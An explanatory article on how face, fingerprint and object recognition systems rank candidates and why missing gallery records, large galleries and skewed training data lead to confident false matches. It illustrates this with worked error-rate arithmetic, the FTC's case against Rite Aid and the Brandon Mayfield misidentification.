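# Coverage gaps and confident errors in biometric and object recognition

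## How recognition systems arrive at an answer

Biometric recognition uses bodily traits, most often the face, fingerprints or iris, to establish who someone is. Object recognition names things in images, such as a dog, a lorry or a road sign. Both now run mostly on neural networks, programs that developers tune on large sets of example images instead of writing rules by hand. Phone locks, border gates, police photo searches and driver-assistance cameras depend on them.

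Biometric and object recognition systems both choose the closest match from the options they have. A face system looks for the stored record most similar to the new picture, and a fingerprint system does the same with patterns of skin ridges. An object classifier picks the best-fitting name from a list that its developers fixed in advance. The right record or name is usually among the options. When it is missing, another one is still the closest available, and the system may return it with a high score.

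### From a face to a score

Suppose a shop camera photographs an unknown man. His picture is the probe, and the gallery is the set of enrolled records, each with a known identity, that the system will search. Grother (2026) describes the steps between probe and gallery in *Face Recognition*, a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Detection finds the face in the frame. Alignment rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers often several hundred entries long, also called a template or feature vector.

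A single number in the list need not correspond to a nameable feature such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Each company has its own format for these lists, called templates. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reported that templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes and that there was no prospect of a common standard.

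Next comes comparison. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings *a* and *b* as arrows from the same starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0 because the arrows are at a right angle. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

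Many products report scores on their own scales, and none of these scores is the probability that two pictures show the same person. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm gave the pair 6803.72 and a 2025 Paravision algorithm gave it 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 Cogent algorithm gave it 2521, which was a failed match.

The simplest systems search a gallery by comparing the probe with every record and sorting the results, though some algorithms work differently, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. (FRTE is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the agency's ongoing test of commercial and academic software.) The top of the sorted list is the candidate list. The system may then remove candidates that score below a threshold, which its owner sets as a matter of policy.

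### From a photo to the name of a thing

An object classifier has no gallery. Its network ends in one raw output, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list, and a higher logit means a better fit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*, and the sum runs over every class on the list. For example, a hypothetical classifier whose only classes are dog, cat and horse might produce logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photo of a dog. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives 84.4% for dog, 11.4% for cat and 4.2% for horse.

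If the model is then shown a fox, the logits might drop to 3, 1 and 0, since nothing on the list fits as well as before. The shares would be exactly the same, including 84.4% for dog, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A share of 84% therefore means that "dog" scored much higher than "cat" and "horse", but it doesn't measure whether the animal was any of the three.

### One comparison or many

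Face systems do two jobs, verification and identification. Verification tests a person's claimed identity with a one-to-one comparison, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's live face with the photo on the document. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that requires no claim. The system searches the whole gallery for a mate, meaning a record of the same person as the probe.

Identification can be closed-set or open-set. In a closed-set task, every probe has a mate on file. Real cases are rare, but the 2019 NIST report gives the examples of a cruise ship on which every passenger is enrolled and the matching of dental records after an air crash. Nearly all other tasks are open-set, meaning that a probe may have no mate. A person arrested for the first time has no earlier mugshot, and an honest applicant for a first driving licence should not closely resemble anyone on file. The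 system should return no high-scoring candidates for such probes. NIST complained in the same report that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches and count how often the mate ranks first, however low its score.

The table illustrates the error rates with invented scores for a gallery of five enrolled people. A camera later takes a new photo, or probe, of each person, and each row lists one probe's scores against the five records.

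| Probe | Ana's record | Ben's record | Carl's record | Dina's record | Emma's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Carl | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Dina | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Emma | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

With the threshold at 0.50, a search with Carl's photo returns Carl at 0.71 and Ben at 0.56. If someone deletes Carl's record and repeats the search, the system returns only Ben. His score is still 0.56 because it depends only on his record and the probe. Testers call someone like Ben a lookalike, meaning a different person whose record the algorithm scores as very similar to the probe.

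The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The table has twenty such comparisons, and two of them (Ben's photo against Carl's record, and Carl's against Ben's) score above the threshold of 0.50, so the FMR is 10%. Real systems have far lower rates. Apple claims about one in a million for Face ID, its phone lock, according to Grother's slides.

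The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of mate-absent searches, those with no mate in the gallery, that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Searching each person's photo against the other four records gives five such searches. Two of them, Ben's and Carl's, return a candidate, so the FPIR is 40%. It is higher than the FMR because each search compares the photo with four strangers, any of whom could score above the threshold, and a bigger gallery makes it more likely that at least one will.

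The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mate-present searches that return the mate within a stated rank and above a stated threshold. With all five records in place, four searches return the right person in first place with a score above 0.50. Emma's search fails because her new photo scores only 0.44 against her own record, so the TPIR is 80%. NIST prefers to publish the complement, called the false negative identification rate (FNIR) or miss rate, which here is 20%.

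Raising the threshold to 0.60 removes both false positives but also misses Ben, whose own record scores 0.58, and the TPIR falls to 60%. No threshold for this gallery identifies all five people and rejects every stranger.

### Two ways to run a search

System owners settle that trade-off differently depending on whether a person will review the results. Grother shows one search with eight candidates, scored from 3.142 down to 0.016. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and a person reviews all eight. In automatic identification, which engineers call "lights out", the threshold is 3.0, so only the top candidate remains and the system treats it as the correct result.

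With no threshold, every mate in the five-person gallery ranks first, even Emma's at 0.44, so the TPIR is 100%. But mate-absent searches also return a full list. According to the 2019 NIST report, a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates has an FPIR of 100%, and the reviewer alone must determine when none of them match. With a threshold of 0.60, the mate-absent searches correctly return no candidates, but the system misses Ben and Emma.

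Cases like Emma's occur in practice. With the algorithms that NIST tested in 2018, at least 5% of images produced scores too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, even though the correct match often still ranked first. An investigator with time to look can recover such a match, but a turnstile cannot.

The same report sorts the common uses by what the person in front of the camera implicitly claims. Someone entering a gym claims to be enrolled. The threshold is high, and staff step in only when the system fails to recognise a member or an impostor turns up. A traveller passing a watchlist camera claims not to be on the list. Most searches should return nothing, and staff review the occasional alarm. A detective with a crime-scene photo has no claim to test and wants leads, so human review is part of every search.

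### How accurate the best systems are

The leading algorithms rarely fail to find an enrolled person when the portraits are good. The trade site Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that the newest algorithm from Idemia Public Security missed 1.11% of enrolled people when searching a gallery of 12 million people with frontal mugshots. This was at an FPIR of 0.1%, meaning that one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned a false candidate. NEC's best entry in the 2019 report missed 5.8% at the same gallery size and FPIR.

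A looser threshold lowers the miss rate further. Biometric Update also gives the Idemia algorithm a miss rate of 0.05% on mugshot databases of 1.6 million and 12 million images. The article names no threshold for that figure, but a rate so far below 1.11% at a similar gallery size suggests a looser one. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, also reached the top of the one-to-many leaderboard in September 2026. Error rates are similarly low in verification, where four developers share the lead on mugshots, rejecting 0.20% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

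These results are for the best software on cooperative subjects, and they do not carry over to every camera. The Idemia algorithm missed 4.74% of mates when the probe came from an airport-style kiosk and 7.50% when it was a profile view. The rankings also do not represent the software in use. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reports that NIST now requires newcomers to its one-to-many test to reach a minimum accuracy in verification first, but a police force or a shop may still be running software bought years ago. Grother lists the use of such legacy algorithms as a separate risk.

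His slides also give the conditions under which a face search should succeed every time. The search must use a recent leading algorithm, the mate's photo must not be too old, and the probe must be free of manipulation and serious quality problems. The database must also contain a mate, which no improvement in the algorithm can ensure.

### Coverage gaps and confident errors

A coverage gap is something a system will encounter in use that is missing from, or thinly represented in, its gallery or training data. The gap is a missing reference if the person in the probe is not enrolled, as with Carl's deleted record. It is a training gap if the training images included few or no examples of some kind of face or object, as with the fox. An object classifier has no gallery, so it can have only training gaps. In face recognition, a training gap can raise similarity scores across a whole group, so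 that different people within the group match too easily even in flawless photographs. NIST's demographics page lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of this.

An operator can fill a missing reference by enrolling the person, if anyone knows who is missing. The operator usually cannot fix a training gap, because installed face recognition software does not change until the supplier upgrades it, and customers seldom retrain it on their own images. Enrolling more people from a group whose members the network has trouble telling apart may even make matters worse, because it adds lookalikes.

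A confident error is a wrong answer with a score high enough that the system or its users would normally accept it. If the system returns Ben for Carl's photo with a score of 0.56 and the threshold is 0.50, that is a confident error. With a threshold of 0.60, the same comparison produces no answer and so no error. In an investigation, where no threshold applies, a wrong answer is a confident error if its score is as high as those the reviewer has come to regard as good.

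Attacks are a separate problem because someone causes the failure deliberately. An attacker may wear a mask to pass as another person, alter their appearance to avoid matching their own record, or submit a passport photo that blends two faces so that both people can travel on it. A coverage gap can cause a failure even when the passer-by is honest and the camera is well run.

In an ordinary miss, Emma is enrolled, but her new photo scores too low and the system fails to return her. Grother attributes most of the remaining misses to very poor images, long gaps between photographs, injury, and the changing faces of children. A miss alone leaves a suspect unfound or a traveller stuck at a gate, but it does not identify the wrong person. A single search can produce both a miss and a confident error when a blurred probe scores low against the same person's enrolled photo and high against a stranger's.

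## Searching for someone who is not in the gallery

A one-to-many search with no threshold always returns someone, because the software ranks the gallery records by their similarity to the probe and one of them has to come first. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, point out that this happens even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery.

In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) suspect that when the person searched for is not in the gallery, a stranger often ranks first because of an incidental similarity, such as expression, beard or lighting. They also link false arrests after police face searches to probe images of people who were not in the gallery.

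Tests that use only enrolled people cannot reveal this problem. HSToday's *FBI’s Facial Recognition System Inadequately Tested, GAO Says* summarises a US Government Accountability Office audit of the FBI's national face search, which had a database of over 30 million photos. Before putting the system into service, the FBI checked how often a list of 50 candidates included the right person, but the auditors found that it had not assessed how often errors occurred. Its officials also did not know how well shorter lists performed, although users sometimes requested them.

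### Why bigger galleries produce more false matches

In a mate-absent search, where the person is not in the gallery, the chance of returning someone above the threshold depends on the false match rate and the number of records. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard model.

Suppose each stranger's record has the same small chance, the FMR, of scoring above the threshold. The chance that one record stays below it is 1 − FMR. The search returns nobody only if all *N* records stay below, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself *N* times. The remaining probability is the chance of at least one false candidate:

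FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

While the result is small, it is close to *N* × FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the FPIR.

In the five-person gallery, the FMR was 10% and each mate-absent search covered four records. The formula gives 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, slightly less than the 40% found by counting. The count is higher because the two false matches in the table fell, by chance, in different searches, while the formula allows for some searches having more than one.

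With an FMR of one in 100 million, a gallery of 12 million records gives an FPIR of about 11%, and a gallery of 19 million gives about 17%. The one-in-a-million rate that Apple claims for its phone lock would be far too high at this scale. Searching 12 million records for someone who is not among them would return twelve false matches on average, and almost every search would return at least one.

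To keep the FPIR at 0.1% with 12 million records, an algorithm that follows the model needs an FMR of about one in 12 billion. NIST made a similar estimate in its 2019 report. It ran 331,254 mate-absent searches against 26.1 million images, or 8.6 trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25% means about 828 of those searches returned false positives, or about one for every 10 billion comparisons.

A larger gallery does much less harm to mate-present searches. The most accurate algorithm in the same tests failed to rank the mate first in 0.26% of searches of 640,000 people and 0.31% of searches of 12 million. The model predicts that, at a fixed threshold, this almost nineteenfold increase in gallery size would raise a small FPIR by the same factor. Ranking suffers less because even the closest lookalikes usually score below the mate. An agency that tracks only how often the mate ranks first will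 therefore notice almost no harm as its gallery grows.

The model assumes that the software compares the probe with each record in turn, but NIST says that a significant minority of one-to-many algorithms do not. Some of these stabilise the highest scores that strangers receive so that the FPIR stays constant as *N* grows. Only trial searches can establish the error rate of these products. The model also assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match, but false match rates differ between demographic groups, so the error rate depends on the gallery's composition as well as its size.

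If the software does follow the model, its owner can raise the threshold as the gallery grows and accept more misses. Bhatta and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds because a setting that suits today's enrolments may not suit next year's. The workload also depends on how often people search. At an FPIR of 0.1%, ten mate-absent searches a day produce a false alarm about every three months, while 10,000 produce ten a day.

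### What a hit is worth

A low FPIR does not mean that a returned candidate is probably right. The FPIR describes mate-absent searches, and the person who receives a hit doesn't know whether the search had a mate. The answer depends on how many searches do. If *s* is the share of searches with a mate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a hit is correct:

P(correct | hit) = *s* × TPIR / [*s* × TPIR + (1 − *s*) × FPIR]

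The table applies this to 1,000 searches by a hypothetical system with a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 5%. It assumes that a mate-present search never returns a wrong candidate.

| Searches with a mate | Correct hits | Searches without a mate | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 900 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 980 | 49 | 27% |

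Every row assumes the same software. A hit multiplies the odds that the search had a mate by TPIR/FPIR, which is 18 here. Even odds become 18 to 1. Odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, so the candidate is still more likely to be wrong than right. Real results would be somewhat worse, because a search that misses the mate can return a lookalike instead.

Better software makes hits much more reliable. A hit from the Idemia algorithm that missed 1.11% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 0.1% would multiply the odds that the person is in the gallery by almost 1,000. Even if only 2% of searches were for someone in the gallery, about 95% of its hits would be correct. But perhaps only one in 10,000 people passing a watchlist camera is on the list, and then only about 9% of its hits would be correct.

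A search with no threshold always returns a candidate, so getting one is no evidence that the person is in the gallery. If 10% of searches are for someone who is in the gallery, the top candidate can be right at most 10% of the time. The scores and photographs may still help a reviewer tell good leads from bad ones.

Little is known about how often police searches have a mate in the database. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* notes that FBI examiners knew most searches of the bureau's fingerprint database ended without an identification. This suggests that mates are often missing but does not prove it, since an examiner may also fail to identify a print because its quality is too poor.

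Laboratories keep records that could narrow the range. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a study of 20,494 crime-scene prints that one laboratory examined in 2018. Examiners recorded "no association" when a database search produced no potential match. The share of searches with that result would set a rough upper limit on how often the matching print was missing from the database. No comparable figure for police face searches appears to be public.

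The share must also vary from one search to the next. A mugshot gallery contains only people police have arrested, so it is more likely to hold a repeat burglar than a first offender. A driving-licence gallery covers far more of the adult population. An investigator who judges hits from both galleries by the same rule of thumb will overrate some and underrate others.

### Enrolling everyone

If missing mates cause false matches, a government could try to enrol everyone. Every search would then have a mate in the gallery, which would be a real improvement if the photographs were good. The leading algorithm in NIST's 2018 tests ranked the mate first in 99.7% of mugshot searches among 12 million people, so a reviewer would nearly always find the right person at the top of the list.

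The gain is smaller with the kind of picture investigators often have. NIST also searched with unposed photographs taken by amateurs and photojournalists, and eight of the better algorithms failed to rank the mate first in 3.3% to 8.8% of searches. With a threshold that held the FPIR to 1%, they missed 30.6% to 38.1% of mates. Current software is more accurate, but a bad enough probe can still score low against its mate, and a bigger gallery contains more strangers who might score higher.

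Enrolling everyone also adds each person's closest lookalikes to the gallery, including relatives. NIST added photographs of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched with photographs of the other. The twins usually matched each other with a lower score than two photographs of the same person would, but the score was very often above even the threshold for an FPIR of 0.1%. Twins and other multiple births made up 3.3% of American live births in the years before the report. If both twins were enrolled, the right one would usually rank first, but the system would often return the other as well.

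For a country of 300 million people, an FMR of one in 100 million would put an average of three strangers above the threshold per search, in addition to the mate. About 95% of searches would return at least one stranger. Reducing that to 11%, the rate for a gallery of 12 million records, would require an FMR of one in 2.5 billion, and the higher threshold would cause more misses.

Enrolling more people also exposes more of them to false matches, because only people in a gallery can appear on its candidate lists. If police ran a million searches a year at an FMR of one in 100 million, each enrolled person would have about a 1% chance every year of appearing as a false candidate. That would produce about 120,000 false candidates a year with 12 million people on file, and three million with 300 million. The police would otherwise have had no reason to look at most of these people.

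Universal enrolment would therefore replace one source of error with another. It makes most sense where probes are good and a false candidate does little harm, and least sense for blurred images in criminal cases. Foreign visitors would still be missing from the gallery unless border authorities enrolled them.

### Stale, poor and mislabelled records

A search can also miss someone who is in the gallery, because their face has changed since enrolment. NIST enrolled the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. At a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, a leading NEC algorithm from 2018 missed the right person in 0.7% of searches when the photographs were at most two years apart and 2.7% when they were more than 14 years apart. A Microsoft algorithm's miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9%. To the user, such a miss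 looks the same as a missing record, but enrolling a newer photograph can fix it.

Mislabelled records cause a different kind of error. If a clerk files Carl's photograph under Ben's name, the software can match Carl's face perfectly and still return the wrong name. Raising the threshold won't help, because the score is high when both photographs show Carl. NIST also found some people in its mugshot data under two identities. When a search returns the second identity, it is counted as a false positive even though the face is the same. Other operational databases contain pictures with no face in them, or with a second face printed on a T-shirt.

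Poor enrolment images were central to the US government's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in some of its shops between 2012 and 2020. In its complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that Rite Aid had built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, mostly on suspicion of shoplifting or other crimes. Many of the images came from security cameras and staff phones, and some were photographs of identity cards or video screens. Rite Aid generally kept the images indefinitely and trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

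One of its suppliers had warned against this, and the FTC quotes the warning in guidance on the case: "Without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." A blurred image can fail to match the person it shows, and the FTC argues that it also makes false alerts more likely.

The system compared every shopper with the watchlist, and very few shoppers can have been on it. According to the FTC, staff recorded thousands of false alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, even though the company generally did not track outcomes. More than 5,000 alerts in that period came from shops over 100 miles from the one that enrolled the person. A picture from a Los Angeles shop produced more than 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert for the same record in California.

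Sharing records across the country gave the software more chances to match someone to a stranger's photo but added few correct matches, since a Los Angeles shoplifter seldom turns up in Philadelphia. An operator can avoid many of these false matches by limiting each camera's gallery to people who could plausibly walk past it.

False alerts were also concentrated on particular records. One enrolment generated over 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 shops. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds that a single person accounted for over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the total in the period the FTC examined. The simple binomial model, in which every record is equally likely to match, does not account for this concentration. A poor photograph or a face that many people resemble could explain such a record. In either case,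 staff who tracked false alerts by record could have found and removed it.

The alerts generally showed shop workers both pictures but not the score. Most records included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Manatt reports that one employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

Rite Aid settled but said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* reports that the settlement banned the company from using the technology for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

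### The Brandon Mayfield case

Large fingerprint galleries carry the same risk. On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him on 6 May. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) explains how the identification went wrong.

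Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features of the print for the computer and searched three files of prints, taken from arrests, civil sources such as government employment, and suspected terrorists. The Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* says that each search returned up to 20 candidates. Green found no match among the civil and terrorist candidates. Among the 20 from the arrest file, he settled on the fourth, Mayfield's left index finger, and then stopped comparing candidates, as was normal practice in the laboratory. A second examiner confirmed the match.

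On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison of the print with Mayfield's was negative, but the FBI stood by its result. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had traced it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, after 14 days in detention, and the FBI later withdrew the identification and apologised.

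Daoud was probably not in the FBI files that Green searched. The evidence for this is indirect but strong. Spanish police had his fingerprints because of an immigration offence, and the FBI laboratory received them only when Spain sent them. If he was not in the files, every candidate on Green's three lists was the wrong person.

Mayfield's fingerprints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985 on a car burglary charge that was later dismissed. The army had also taken his prints, but the FBI had never added them to its searchable civil file, so the search could not have returned him without the arrest record.

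Green marked 15 points of agreement between the print from the bag and Mayfield's finger, and other FBI examiners later used ten of those features to identify Daoud. The Inspector General called this much resemblance between two men's prints extremely unusual. The other five features had no counterpart in Daoud's finger. The investigators concluded that Green had reasoned backwards, finding details in the blurred print because he had already seen them in Mayfield's.

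An unusual resemblance is much easier to find in a large gallery. The FBI's database held prints from more than 47 million people, or over 470 million fingers. If each finger had only a one in 470 million chance of resembling the Madrid print closely enough to mislead an examiner, the binomial formula would still give a 63% chance that the database contained at least one such finger. The Inspector General also noted that a database search looks for both the true source and the closest non-matches, which are most likely to confuse an examiner. The risk is far lower when police compare the print with those of a suspect they found by other means.

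Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner, had served for 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. His count suggests a real danger, but estimating its size would also require knowing how many correct identifications began with a computer search.

Clean fingerprints are much easier to search. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* describes a NIST test in which Tech5's software missed 0.1% of mates among 1.6 million index-finger images, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% or lower. Those prints came from known people under controlled conditions. The Madrid print was unclear, and examiners could not reliably tell whether some of its ridges ended or split.

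Some members of an outside panel that the FBI convened blamed the error on the suggestive power of a database match. The Inspector General was unconvinced, because the computer had ranked three other people above Mayfield and Green had already rejected every candidate on two other lists. The Inspector General thought the resemblance between the prints had first misled the examiners. Hiding the scores and ranks would therefore probably not have prevented the mistake.

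The FBI examiners could have avoided the mistake even though Daoud was not in the gallery. The upper left part of the print plainly did not fit Mayfield, and they explained the difference away as a second touch of the finger. The laboratory now requires examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any candidate. The gallery has also grown. The Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) put the criminal file at more than 67.2 million people and the civil file at 26.3 million prints.

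## Skewed training data and false matches between faces

Face recognition software falsely matches strangers from some groups far more often than strangers from others. The standard explanation is that training sets contain few people from the affected groups. A network learns to tell apart the people in its training set, so when it has few examples from a group, it gives that group's faces similar embeddings. Two strangers from the group then often score above a match threshold that works well for everyone else.

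This could happen if, for example, a training set had 9,900 people from group A and 100 from group B. The set would contain 49 million pairs of different people from A, but only 4,950 such pairs from B. Training penalises the network for confusing people, so nearly all of that pressure goes into telling As apart. The network mostly needs to tell a B from As, and it can do so using features that all Bs share, but those features do not help it tell one B from another.

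This reasoning is plausible but hard to check fully, because commercial developers rarely publish what is in their training sets. Outsiders can still measure how often finished products make false matches, and researchers can train their own networks on different mixes of faces to see whether the mix matters.

### How large the differences are

The best-known measurements come from NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). Most of the algorithms tested falsely matched African and East Asian people more often than East Europeans, but some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

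That exception is some of the best evidence for the training argument. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, Chinese software should have produced more false matches for them too. Its developers probably trained on many more East Asian faces. But a developer's country is only a rough guide to its training data, and these companies may also have tuned their products on East Asian customers.

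The same groups still tend to have the most false matches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, lists more false matches among Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young, though with exceptions. False matches vary much more between groups than missed matches do.

One of NIST's examples is an algorithm from Innovatrics, with a threshold that gives a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. When NIST compared strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

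The disparity varies widely between products. One algorithm on the leaderboard has an estimated FMR about four times as high for West African women as for East European women, while another's is about 60 times as high. A buyer therefore cannot infer the size of the problem from the group alone.

NIST attributes the differences to developers not training on diverse data and not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. But NIST's tests measure finished software, so they cannot show whether these are the causes.

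### Changing the training mix

Testing whether skewed training data causes an accuracy gap between men and women requires comparing networks that differ only in their training data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks using seven mixes of male and female faces, two training sets and three training methods. Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set had more male than female images, but that mix did not give the best accuracy for either sex.

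Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found something similar for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Their networks showed less bias when trained only on African faces than when trained on a racially balanced set. Mixes that favoured African faces also gave more equal results than balanced ones. Adding more images of people already in the training set, instead of adding new people, sometimes raised accuracy for every group.

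Training only on African faces did not move the disadvantage to everyone else, as it should have if coverage were all that mattered. Perhaps some groups need more examples than others, or networks learn more widely useful features from some faces. The mix of training faces clearly affects the outcome in these experiments, but equal numbers from each group do not guarantee equal error rates. It is also uncertain how far results from academic networks apply to commercial products, which may have much larger training sets.

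### Lighting, hair and age

Lighting is an alternative explanation. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2023), Wu, Albiero and colleagues found more false matches when both photographs in a pair were underexposed or both were overexposed. Such photographs contain less facial detail. A camera set for light skin may underexpose many dark-skinned people in the same way, making them look more alike to the software.

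New Zealand's government found a possible example of this when it tested an identity-checking system. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives an overall false match rate of 0.09%, with some variation in false accepts for Māori and Pasifika people. Officials reviewed the images and attributed the variation at least partly to image quality.

Poor photographs cannot explain all of the difference, however, because NIST found the large gaps with well-controlled frontal portraits. The agency says that poor quality may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have not yet established when each happens. The effect on misses is clearer, because underexposing dark skin or placing the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person can lower the score between two photographs of the same person.

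Hair also affects misses more than false matches. Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, noted that women's hairstyles often cover more of the face. When they compared images with equal amounts of visible face, women's miss rate went from higher than men's to lower. They explained the false matches differently, finding that images of two different women are inherently more alike than images of two different men.

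NIST likewise says that false positives arise mainly from anatomical similarity. This explanation need not conflict with the training argument, because how alike two faces are depends on the features compared, and training determines which features a network uses. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that better features can separate faces that other software confuses.

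It is harder to explain why false matches vary with age. Children and old people may be scarce in training sets, but young faces may also differ less from one another. NIST found a significant rate of false matches even between males and females aged 12 to 20. Anyone comparing ethnic groups therefore needs groups of similar age, or part of the effect of age will look like an effect of ethnicity.

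### Misclassified gender is a different error

Discussions of biased face recognition often cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. They asked three commercial products to label 1,270 faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

These products were classifiers that chose between two labels, so they could not name the wrong person. The study is good evidence that a product can work well for one group and badly for another, but a 34.7% error rate in classifying gender does not imply any particular false match rate. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* notes that NIST referred to Buolamwini's work in its 2019 study and urged caution in drawing conclusions from such research. NIST still lists confusing face analysis with face recognition as a common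 fault in press coverage.

### How the gallery changes a group's error rate

Even if two groups had the same FMR, the one with more records in the gallery could have more false positives. To separate the two effects, NIST extends the binomial model to several groups. For a mate-absent search with a probe from group *i*:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^*n*ⱼ

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of gallery records from group *j*, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from groups *i* and *j* falsely match. Π multiplies the terms for all the groups together. When the rates are small, the result is close to the expected number of false matches, the sum of FMRᵢⱼ × *n*ⱼ over the groups.

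Suppose a gallery has 800,000 records from group A and 200,000 from group B. Two strangers from A falsely match at a rate of 1 in 10 million, two strangers from B at 1 in 1 million, and a person from A and a person from B at 1 in 100 million. A search for someone from B who is not enrolled produces an average of 0.2 false matches with B records and 0.008 with A records, so the chance of at least one false match is about 19%. For someone from A who is not enrolled, the chance is about 8%, even though the gallery has four times as many A records.

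Now suppose the police double the number of B records, perhaps hoping to improve the system's coverage of that group.

| Gallery and software | FPIR for A | FPIR for B |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 A and 200,000 B records | 7.9% | 18.8% |
| 800,000 A and 400,000 B records | 8.1% | 33.5% |
| The larger gallery, with B's within-group FMR reduced to 1 in 10 million | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Enrolling more people from group B helps the system find those people, but it nearly doubles the chance of a false match for people in group B who are not enrolled. Better software reduces that chance even with the larger gallery.

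The people already enrolled also face unequal risks. With the original gallery, 1,000 mate-absent searches for each group would produce about 88 false matches with A records and 202 with B records. Because the gallery also holds fewer Bs, each enrolled B would be about nine times as likely as an enrolled A to appear as a false candidate. Searching for Bs more often would raise their risk further.

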